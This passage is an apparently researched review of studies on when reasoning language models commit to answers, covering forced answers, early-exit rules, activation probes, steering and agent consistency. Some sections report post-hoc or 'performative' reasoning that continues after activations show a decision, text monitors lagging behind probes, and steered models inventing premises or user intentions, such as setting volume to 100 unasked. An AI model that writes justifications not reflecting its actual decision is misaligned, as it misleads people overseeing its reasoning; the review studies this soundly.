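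A smaller problem is that the researchers read *p*ᵢ from the first token of the answer. If the final answer is 49 and the model is leaning towards 420, both may begin with the token "4", and the method would overstate the model's confidence in 49. They discarded traces where this happened, which removed about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma's on AIME 2025.

### A definition based on the model's own probabilities

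Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure of commitment that doesn't depend on what the model goes on to write. They point out that if a model always picks the most probable token, restarting it from the middle of its own text will produce the same continuation and the same answer. The unchanged answer then shows only that the procedure is deterministic.

Their finite-answer theory instead asks how probable each possible answer is at a given moment. The researchers first list the phrases that would express each answer, such as "Verdict: yes". If *x* is the text so far and a phrase *y* has tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, its score is

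*S*(*y*) = log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log P(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

This is the log probability that the model would write the whole phrase next. Each answer's total is the sum of the probabilities of its phrases, and its share is that total divided by the sum of all the answers' totals. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", the shares depend only on δ, the difference in log probability that Zhang and colleagues use to determine when the model commits to an answer.

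Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3-4B with small arithmetic questions and a fixed format that put the verdict last.

| Question | Runs | Tokens before the answer | Lead in tokens | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum of four numbers even? | 96 | 43 | 17 | 100% |
| The same, with a reworded prompt | 96 | 54 | 20 | 100% |
| The same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 41 | 17 | 100% |
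| Is one sum greater than another? | 64 | 37 | 31 | 84% |

The main result is that the preference settled before the answer was visible under all four conditions. In this small sample, early commitment was not a sign of error. The preference settled an average of about 33 tokens before the answer was visible in the right runs, compared with about 19 in the eight wrong ones. The last question, the only one the model got wrong, might suggest otherwise, because the preference typically settled there after about five tokens.

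Like the boundary, this commitment time is known only afterwards. Simple rules that stop at the first strong preference can stop too early, although Zhang and colleagues trained better ones for these controlled questions. The measure also depends on the chosen phrases. In a stricter replication where every answer fitted the expected format, the leads were shorter but still positive.

### How often reasoning changes the answer

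In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the forced-answer method to four kinds of task and included questions that a model could answer without reasoning. On average, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens after the last change.

Models often switched answers for a sentence or two and then switched back, so Datta and colleagues did a separate count of changes that lasted several sentences. The table gives the share of queries with at least one change, calculated by subtracting the published share with no changes from 100%.

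| Task | Qwen3-4B, any change | Qwen3-4B, lasting change | gpt-oss-20b, any change | gpt-oss-20b, lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical answer | 81% | 77% | 90% | 85% |
| Multiple choice | 41% | 33% | 44% | 36% |
| Writing a search query | 47% | 37% | 25% | 3% |
| Choosing a tool | 2% | 1% | 13% | 4% |

The 32% average depends as much on the mix of tasks as on the model. Reasoning usually changed the model's answer on mathematics problems with a numerical answer, but almost never did when the model was choosing a tool. An unchanged answer isn't necessarily premature, because the model may have been right from the start.

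The commitment point can also depend on which changes of answer are counted. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found that models committed to their arithmetic answers only near the end, but it disregarded every right forced answer that came before a wrong one. Under that rule, one brief slip late in the reasoning is enough to make the commitment look late.

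### When a forced answer misleads

A forced answer may be wrong because the model had not finished calculating. In the train example, the model might say 215 after sentence 1 only because that is the last number it worked out.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, measured this problem by comparing forced answers with free continuations. They cut the reasoning at every 10% of its length, up to 90%, and let the model continue freely from each cut eight times. They call an answer recoverable once at least six of the eight continuations reach the correct answer, or seven for models with their thinking mode switched off. By that measure, 52–88% of the reasoning tokens came after the answer became recoverable.

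Forced answers did much worse from the same cuts. Wang and Zhu cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning at 10% on 500 mathematics problems. The answer was recoverable in 70% of them, but the forced answer was right in only 34%. In 208 problems (42%), the answer was recoverable but the forced answer was wrong. For example, when asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the model reached −50 in all eight continuations but gave 50 when forced.

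On the mathematics problems, recovering the correct answer from the 10% cut shows mainly that the model can solve the problem, not that it has settled on an answer. Wang and Zhu conclude that models have the answer before they can state it, but in their control experiments the free continuations were about as long as the reasoning they replaced, so the model still had to do the remaining work. Eight attempts from scratch also did almost as well as eight from the 10% cut. On harder science questions, the early reasoning seems to have contributed more. The measure also counts only correct answers, so it can't detect a commitment to a wrong one.

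The experiment is more useful as a warning about forced answers. Wang and Zhu show that the gap between the two methods can't exceed the total variation distance between free and forced output, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outcomes. This limit follows from the definition of the distance and doesn't explain why forced answers fail. But the gap ranged from 39 to 94 percentage points across five wordings of the demand, so the demand itself affects the model's answer. The gap had shrunk to less than five points by 70% of the way through the reasoning.

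Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, that models sometimes kept reasoning in the space meant for the answer after a forced stop. The recorded answer then reflects more reasoning than the researcher meant to allow.

### Whether a wrong answer would have corrected itself

Some errors do settle early. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) studies Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers scored the answer options at five points in the reasoning behind the model's wrong answers. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option was in the lead by the halfway point and stayed there. The researchers call this premature commitment, but without the same figure for right answers, the result can't show that settling early makes an error more likely.

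To find out whether such an answer is beyond rescue, researchers have to let the reasoning continue. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, did this with Qwen3.5-4B on 768 questions about logic, reading passages and science. While the model reasoned, a probe estimated the probability of each answer option. The system measured how concentrated these probabilities were as

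*q* = 1 − *H*/log *K*

where *K* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. A *q* of 0 means that no option is favoured, and a *q* of 1 means that one option has all the probability. The system stopped the reasoning once *q* reached 0.70.

In Zheng and Chen's experiment, cutting the reasoning short on 369 questions gave 344 right answers. They then compared all 369 answers with a second run that followed exactly the same reasoning but continued until the model finished or reached 1,024 tokens. In the longer run, two of the 25 wrong answers became right, and none of the right answers became wrong.

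Continuing the same reasoning therefore rarely helped when the model was confident in answers like these. But the sample had only 25 errors, so the true share that continuing would correct could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The model was also small and the token limit short. In a separate comparison without early exits, doubling the limit to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy from 85.6% to 87.1%, so a higher limit might have allowed the model to correct a few more errors.

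The 23 persistent errors may not have been premature. In some cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge or skill to answer. In others, it may have overlooked a fact in the question, as Qwen3-8B did when it recommended walking to the car wash. Extra reasoning also did little to correct that error, although nine of the ten correct answers in Jo's 210 runs came with extended thinking. Either kind of error could persist through further reasoning, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to point out the overlooked fact and see whether the answer changes.

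A model can recover from a wrong turn in its reasoning when it hasn't settled on it. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) showed this in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics problems. At 90 points in the reasoning where the model answered correctly if forced to answer, they inserted a sentence claiming to have found an error and naming a wrong answer. Forced to answer right after that sentence, the model was correct 32% of the time and repeated the planted answer 64% of the time. But when they let it continue reasoning, it finished with the correct answer in 94% of cases, almost exactly as often as without the inserted sentence.

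The planted answer resembles the anchors in experiments on doctors, but its effect did not last. If the model had been forced to answer just after the planted sentence, it would have seemed committed to the wrong answer when it was about to correct itself. But the model had already reached the right answer when the sentence was inserted, so the result may not hold for a misleading claim that comes before the model has worked anything out.

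### When more reasoning loses a right answer

A model can also make the opposite error and reason its way out of a right answer. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by running four new continuations from each of 379 points where the same model's forced answer was correct. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points, so the losses came from the other 31.

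Accuracy figures for long reasoning can make this look much more common than it is. In the same model, accuracy among traces still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that the traces that kept going became 8.5 points more accurate, but losing the traces that had finished lowered the average by 16.8 points. Traces on easier problems tend to finish early and correctly, so those still running are mostly on harder ones. Continuing traces improved in all six models they tested, although the models were all small and the problems were all mathematical.

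Stopping early can prevent some of these losses. *GLOBE* (2026), an early-exit method, stops when the confidence of a trial answer is high enough or the reasoning starts to repeat itself. The paper reports that early exits on school mathematics problems corrected 29.8% of the errors a Qwen model made with its full reasoning and spoiled 0.94% of its right answers. At those rates, stopping early raises accuracy whenever the full reasoning gets more than about 3% of answers wrong. This method corrects errors by shortening the reasoning, whereas a second look at a diagnosis adds to it.

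### Why early exit and error correction need different detectors

Zhou and colleagues express the value of stopping as the difference between two probabilities:

value of stopping = P(right if the model answers now) − P(right if it continues)

Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, but if stopped now, the first would be right 75% of the time and the second 25%. Stopping would then raise accuracy by 25 percentage points on the first trace and lower it by 25 on the second. A detector that predicts only whether the final answer will be right gives both traces the same score, so it can't be used to choose which one to stop. Stopping also saves computation, so it can be worthwhile even when it doesn't change the chance of a right answer.

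An early-exit system succeeds if the forced answer is no worse than the one the model would have reached, even if both are wrong. A system meant to correct errors has to find the cases where both are wrong, so it needs different information. The table applies this distinction to Zheng and Chen's 369 early exits.

| Answer when stopped | Answer after continuing | Exits | For early exit | For correcting errors |
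|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 344 | Stop and save tokens | Leave alone |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | Stop and keep the right answer | Stop before the answer changes |
| Wrong | Right | 2 | Continue | Let the reasoning run |
| Wrong | Wrong | 23 | Stop and save tokens | Try something other than more reasoning |

Zheng and Chen's early-exit system made only two harmful decisions in 369, but it would be almost useless for detecting wrong answers, because it treated the 23 persistent errors exactly like the 344 right answers. *Prune to Probe* (2026) describes another early-exit method, which briefly disturbs the model's activations to see whether its decision is stable, and warns against using the method's stopping rule to verify that an answer is correct.

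Even the easier task of recognising a settled answer is hard while the model is still reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues compared ten early-exit methods on five models, and none was best on every task. One method, Answer Convergence, stops when successive forced answers agree. On mathematics and science questions, it was 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate than full reasoning, depending on the model. Many answers that looked settled would evidently have improved with more reasoning. Another method kept almost all the accuracy but saved few tokens.

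Estimates differ on how much accuracy a perfect stopping rule could add. Zhou and colleagues found a gain of about two points with a rule that knows the correct answer and picks the best place to stop. A similar rule in Nguyen and colleagues' study raised gpt-oss-20b from 82.4% to 89.4% on mathematics and science. That rule tried up to 12 lengths of reasoning and counted a question as solved if any of them produced the correct answer, so some of the gain probably came from lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions. Neither gain includes questions that the model gets wrong wherever its reasoning stops.

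Trying to fix those persistent errors with a detector that recognises only settled answers would also put right answers at risk, because the detector would flag both. Among the 369 early exits, 7% of the answers were wrong. An intervention that corrected 30% of these would gain seven or eight answers, but would do net harm if it spoiled more than about 2% of the right ones. A larger margin for such damage would require a detector that could tell wrong answers from right ones when both had passed the same confidence test.

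## Reading an answer from activations before it is written

Forcing a model to answer early interrupts its reasoning, and the wording of the request can change the answer. A probe avoids both problems because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. Researchers can use it to look for the model's eventual answer at any point, even at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning.

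### How a difference-of-means probe works

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used one of the simplest kinds of probe. They gave models yes-or-no questions in a prompt that ended with "Let's think step by step:" and recorded the activations at the final colon. The models then reasoned and answered as usual. For each layer, the researchers built and scored a probe as follows:

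1. They sorted 500 training questions by the answer the model went on to give and averaged the activations in each group, which gave *μ*(yes) and *μ*(no).
2. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, *w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no).
3. They scored each of 500 new questions by the cosine of the angle between its activations *x* and that direction:

score = (*x* · *w*) / (|*x*| |*w*|)

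Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for "yes" and (1, 5) for "no". The direction *w* would be (3, −4). A new question with activations (3, 0) would score 9/(3 × 5) = 0.6, and one with activations (0, 2) would score −8/(2 × 5) = −0.8, so the probe would rank the first as more likely to end in "yes". Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so the researchers didn't have to choose a cut-off between "yes" and "no".

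The labels are the model's own answers, right or wrong, so the probe learns to predict what the model will say. Cox and colleagues also varied which answer was option A and which was option B, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

### Answers that are readable from the prompt

The five models tested were from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and were not specially trained to reason at length. The table's last column shows the average change in accuracy when the models wrote out their reasoning, calculated from the published scores.

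| Task | Example | AUROC before reasoning | Gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Could a soldier at Iwo Jima have used an iPhone? | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 |
| Social norms | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 |
| Sports | Is it plausible that Kylian Mbappe "went in studs up"? | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 |
| Logical deduction | Which of three books is leftmost? | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 |

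AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest on logical deduction, where a model has to combine several statements. Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out those answers while they write.

However, how well an answer can be read early is only loosely related to how much reasoning helps. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes did much better. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained most from reasoning (from 65% to 90%) and also had the most readable answers. The published probe scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the test questions.

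The probes predicted the model's own answers, including many wrong ones. Gemma 2 2B answered only 77% of the anachronism questions correctly, but the probe predicted the model's answers with an AUROC of 0.997. A probe that tracked only the correct answer would have misranked many of the model's wrong answers.

To see whether the models needed their reasoning, Cox and colleagues took 50 right answers from each model on each task and replaced the reasoning with "...". In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed. They then replaced the reasoning with a version containing a small mistake that pointed to the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, this changed 52–78% of the answers, even though they had been almost perfectly readable in advance.

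### Pushing the answer the other way

A probe may read something that merely accompanies the answer and has no influence on it. Cox and colleagues tested this by steering with a multiple of the probe's direction at every token after the prompt:

*x*′ = *x* + *α*·*w*

A positive *α* pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They started from questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they also pushed it in random directions at right angles to *w* and of the same length.

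Pushing activations along the probe's direction changed more answers than pushing them along random directions, for every model and task. But random pushes still often changed around half the answers, as would happen if the model were guessing between "yes" and "no". The difference was clearest in the two largest models, whose answers changed less often under random pushes.

The researchers used GPT-5-mini to check the reasoning behind the changed answers and found two kinds of failure. In confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then accepted an implausible sentence about him. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Another model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then called that same statement implausible.

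In a random sample of 200 changed answers, GPT-5-mini found confabulation alone in 47, non-entailment alone in 40 and both in 108. Some of the reasoning with both failures was gibberish, and such cases became more common with stronger steering. Steering therefore did some general damage to the models' reasoning as well as redirecting it.

The cases of non-entailment suggest that steering can change an answer without first changing the reasons for it. But the steering continued while the model was writing its answer, so it may simply have made the word "yes" or "no" more likely. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins.

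They also repeated the experiment on gpt-oss-20b, which its developers had trained to reason before answering. AUROC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where it was still above 0.9. Even there, steering along the probe's direction changed hardly any more answers than steering along random directions, perhaps because this model relies more on what it writes.

### Following the answer through the reasoning

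*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked answers throughout the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. A probe that read one token at a time predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer to four-option questions with an average accuracy of only 32%. Cox and colleagues always read the same position in the prompt, but this probe had to work anywhere in a long text, and most tokens don't carry the answer.

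Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe. It learns which tokens are informative, takes a weighted average of the activations up to the current point, and predicts the answer from that average. This raised accuracy to 88%. A similar probe trained on random labels scored 28%. This is a weak control because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions.

They compared the probe with forced answers and with a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning so far. The monitor named the answer it expected or replied that the text gave no clear indication. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests general knowledge, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science.

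On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the beginning, while the monitor needed much more of the text. On the harder questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The table shows how much the probe's rate of improvement differed from the monitor's. A value near 0 means the answer became clearer in the activations and in the text at about the same rate.

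| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps deliberating in writing after its activations already show strong confidence in an answer. The monitor reading the text may have predicted the answer later than the activations showed it partly because it was instructed not to solve the question and to withhold a prediction when in doubt. A monitor more willing to guess might have predicted the answer sooner from the same text.

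A question's difficulty also depends on the model. On the same easier questions, average probe accuracy was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one and 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. Larger models can probably answer more of the questions without working them out.

Researchers can also use the probe to choose when to stop the model. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the easier questions and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the harder questions, it saved 33% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy.

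### What a "wait" reveals

Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four answer options three times. The probe already assigned the final answer more than 90% confidence at the end of the prompt, and that confidence never changed.

The other question was about the output of a line of code in Python 3. The probe first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. Even then, the model was not committed to that answer. At step 38, it identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

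To see whether such changes of course are usually real, the researchers had a language model mark every point at which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation, often with a word such as "wait". In 215 of the 522 traces, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never dropped below it. These traces had 0.020 marked points per step, while the others had 0.045. In gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

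A "wait" is therefore a sign that the model may be uncertain about the question, though confident traces contained about half as many as uncertain ones. It is a poor guide to when the model changes its answer. On the easier questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this pattern disappeared on the harder ones. The results also depended on how many steps the researchers looked at and how large a shift had to be to count.

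### Decisions to use a tool

A model can also lean early toward an action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to call a tool such as a weather service. Before the models had written any reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The predictions got worse early in the reasoning and became almost perfect by its end. The probe's first prediction matched its last more than 80% of the time, so some of the early leans must have changed.

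The researchers also steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they steered towards or away from the call. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions. These were reasoning models, so the weak effect Cox and colleagues saw in gpt-oss-20b doesn't hold for all such models or all kinds of decision.

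In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music when it wasn't steered, but with steering it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared Qwen3-4B's reasoning with and without steering. On one benchmark, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had produced a tool call, and in 53 of these they found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

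A probe might predict these decisions from information about the request, without detecting a decision the model has already made. If a prompt asks for music but the only tool it lists is a volume control, the text already makes a tool call unlikely. Researchers can check for this by measuring how well the text alone predicts the decision.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) made this comparison for Qwen3-8B as it decided whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Before the model reasoned, its activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from the text alone. After it reasoned, they reached 0.976, but by then the probe could have read the decision from the reasoning text. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. Its activations at the end of the prompt predicted the decision with an AUROC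 of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text, so they contained a decision that the text alone did not reveal.

### The car wash and the early lean

Jo's car-wash question, which Qwen3-8B nearly always answered with "walk", contains a cue that favours the wrong answer. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports that Gemini and DeepSeek make the same mistake when the car wash is 50 metres away. It attributes the error to salience bias, in which the stated distance draws attention away from the unstated fact that the car has to be there.

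The mistake depends on the model and the prompt. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered correctly when given only the question, but did so 85% of the time when told to set out the situation, task, action and result (STAR). Qwen3-8B, however, recommended walking in every run with a STAR prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with STAR alone, but in no more than 30% when STAR was part of a longer prompt.

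When Jo let Qwen3-8B reason at length but limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, fewer runs wrongly recommended walking. Most of the runs without a recommendation had run out of tokens while still reasoning, however, and with a limit of 4,096, the rate of wrong recommendations returned to 85–100%, depending on the prompt.

Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It needs no new training for each task. Jo gave it activations from just before the recommendation in 22 runs and asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive.

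| Source of the activations | Oracle said "walk" |
|---|---|
| Runs that recommended walking | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Runs that recommended driving | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| All car-wash runs | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Unrelated prompts | 4 of 23 (17%) |

In eight readings across these runs, the tokens the oracle read included "drive" or "driving" but not "walk". It still answered "walk" in five of them, so it wasn't just repeating nearby words.

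The oracle's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question, though. As a check, Jo gave the oracle activations from the recommendation itself in the 16 "walk" runs. It identified the answer in only two runs when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", but in 11 when asked to choose between walking and driving. An oracle may therefore fail to find an answer because of how the question is worded. Even the better wording missed the answer in five runs, although the model was already stating it.

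The six "drive" runs show that an early lean is not always a commitment. Interrupting a run whenever the oracle output "walk" would have interrupted five of these six correct runs and only ten of the 16 wrong ones.

The timing is puzzling, because Jo took these readings immediately before the model recommended driving, when it should already have settled on that answer. The oracle may have detected that the short distance was still influencing the model toward walking, even after its reasoning had favored driving. Or it may have worked out the question from the activations and, being a language model itself, made the common mistake of answering "walk". Six runs are too few to tell. Jo also found no significant increase in "walk" readings as the runs approached their answers, so the experiment doesn't show when the model began to lean toward walking or whether that lean grew stronger.

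### Arithmetic answers form during the reasoning

On some tasks, little or none of the answer can be read from the activations at the start. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained a separate probe for each token position and layer to read the value of A or B, which was always a single digit.

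Before the models began their written reasoning, the best probes for A were right only 18–26% of the time. During the reasoning, accuracy reached 93–100%. The value of B, which takes one step to calculate, was easier to read beforehand, with 29–67% accuracy. The models solved nearly all the problems, so the low early scores don't reflect a lack of ability.

Both this study and the one by Cox and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, though Cox and colleagues used the version trained to follow instructions. Its answers about anachronisms were almost perfectly readable at the end of the prompt, but the probes for two-step sums were right only 18% of the time. Although the two measures aren't directly comparable, the contrast suggests that early commitment depends heavily on the task. Kudo and colleagues point out that a model can answer sports questions from knowledge, but has to combine facts from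 the prompt to answer their sums and the logical deduction questions.

They then replaced some of the activations with those from a different problem. Replacing activations from the question had little effect on the final answer, but replacing those from the later part of the written reasoning often changed it to the other problem's answer. Because the researchers kept the reasoning text fixed, the test couldn't detect whether the question influenced the answer by affecting what the model wrote.

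*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found similarly late answers on other multi-step tasks. When a model had to count digits to decide whether a total was odd or even, its answer could be read from its activations only after it had counted them all. Earlier activations contained some hints of the answer, but on most tasks predictions based on them were less accurate than the model's own answers without reasoning. On such tasks, a detector at the end of the prompt would find little, and an intervention there would act before the model had an answer to reconsider.

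### The final answer or the next word?

A probe that finds an answer partway through the reasoning may have detected only what the model is about to write, rather than its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these possibilities using puzzles with several named candidates. They trained two probes on activations from just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, one to predict the name about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

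For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 97% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing. The second was right 22% of the time, barely above the 19% expected from guessing. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to state it. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer in its conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

Han and colleagues also replaced the activations before one name with those from before another. This changed the next name in 70% of cases but the final answer in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. A detector that reacted to the coming name would therefore have reported a decision when the model was only about to mention a name.

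This problem doesn't affect probes at the end of the prompt, such as those of Cox and colleagues, because the model isn't yet about to write its answer. It also doesn't affect every probe used during reasoning, since Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they used an attention probe on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU questions. When the model was about to mention a different option, its final answer was easier to read than that option. The final answer was also readable before the model had mentioned any option by letter, with accuracy 40 percentage points above the baseline. The model, task and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so the researchers can't say which difference reversed the result.

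Qwen3-8B answered 102 of these questions incorrectly. On those, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. The probe could read a wrong answer while the model was still reasoning, but its prediction did not show that the answer was wrong.

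## Can a detector tell a wrong commitment from a right one?

Han and colleagues' probe could predict a model's wrong answer without showing that it was wrong, because what a detector can find depends on what researchers train and test it to predict.

| What the detector predicts | What researchers check it against | Output when the model has settled on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is coming | The model's own later answer | The wrong answer |
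| Whether the process has settled | Later changes in the answer or behaviour | "Settled" |
| Whether the answer will be right | An answer key | A warning, if the detector works |

An answer probe is scored as correct whenever it predicts "walk" and the model then recommends walking to the car wash, even though that recommendation is wrong. A detector of settled answers is no better at finding errors, as Zheng and Chen's early-exit system showed.

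Training on an answer key gives the detector the right target, but the activations must also contain information about whether the answer is wrong. If a model lacks a fact, its activations can't show that its answer conflicts with that fact. They may still show that the topic is unfamiliar or that two options are close, and a detector can infer from these signs that the answer is probably wrong. If the model has thoroughly learned a falsehood, its activations may show neither sign.

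### Whether repeated runs have settled

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, studied settling in an agent, a model that works in steps and uses tools. Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA by searching for documents. Half were easy yes-or-no comparisons, and half were hard questions that needed at least two rounds of retrieval. At each step, the agent wrote a thought, took an action such as a search, and read the result. It attempted every question ten times, with enough randomness for the runs to differ. For each question, the researchers did the following:

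1. They recorded the activations at the last token the agent wrote in step 4, halfway through the model's layers.
2. They calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of runs and averaged the results.
3. Once the runs had finished, they divided the standard deviation of the number of steps by its mean. Runs of 12 and 13 steps therefore count as much less variable than runs of 5 and 25.

The more similar the activations were at step 4, the less the runs varied in length (*r* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.51 to −0.16). This correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions. Mehta and Datta chose this step and layer after searching 55 combinations, but the result remained significant after correcting for that search. The correlation was stronger in Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65), and on a second set of questions it reached −0.83 for Llama, though the best step and layer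 changed each time.

They also built a monitor to predict which questions would produce stable runs. Using the first four steps of only three runs per question, it had an average AUROC of 0.81, but this score appears to come from an easier test, in which the monitor only had to separate the most stable fifth of the questions from the least stable fifth. With all ten runs, the monitor scored 0.97 on that test. The same type of monitor scored 0.73 when it had to divide all the questions into a stable half and an unstable half.

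Similarity in the retrieved text explains much of the correlation. When two runs retrieve the same documents, the model's activations are similar and it tends to behave similarly afterwards. The similarity of the text predicted variability better than the activations did (*r* = −0.63), and when Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the activations were no longer significantly correlated with variability. The original correlation also came entirely from the easy questions (−0.57). On the hard ones, where a warning would be most useful, it was −0.02.

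High similarity did not mean the answer was right. The researchers compared 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly with 21 that it usually got wrong while mostly repeating the same answer. Average similarity was 0.903 for the first group and 0.932 for the second, which is not a significant difference. Similarity also didn't predict whether the runs would agree on an answer.

Some of those 21 answers may have been right, though. The scoring seems to have required the exact text of the reference answer, and it put the agent's accuracy at 70%. In a later experiment with more lenient scoring, the agent was right about 92% of the time and consistently wrong on only four of 100 questions. The comparison therefore needs repeating with more answers that are definitely wrong.

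The experiment also can't show that any commitment was premature. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they never observed an agent rejecting evidence that should have changed its course.

### Telling the agent to commit

In the later experiment, Mehta and Datta tried to make the agent settle. They let it work through the first three steps, then continued the run from that point in three ways. In one, they added nothing. In another, they told the agent to choose a reasoning strategy, state it and not change it. In the third, they added filler text as long as that instruction, telling the agent to carry on as normal.

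| Measure | Nothing added | Filler | Told to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability in run length | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Similarity of activations at step 4 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The instruction to commit reduced variability by 28% compared with the filler. Compared with adding nothing, it reduced variability by 15%, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Part of the 28% may therefore be due to the filler disrupting the runs. The filler also made activations more similar, even though the runs became, if anything, more variable. Shared text can therefore raise the similarity score without making behaviour more stable.

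Prompting the agent to commit did not improve its accuracy. Of the 89 questions that it consistently answered correctly without the prompt, 88 stayed consistently correct with it, and all four that it consistently answered incorrectly stayed incorrect. Questions whose runs became much more uniform tended to lose a little accuracy (*r* = −0.32). Mehta and Datta advise against general use of the prompt because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

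### Probes trained on an answer key

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct. They took chains of thought from six reasoning models and split them where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new approach. Another language model found the answer reached in each part and compared it with the answer key. The probe used the activations at the end of each part to estimate the probability that the part's answer was right.

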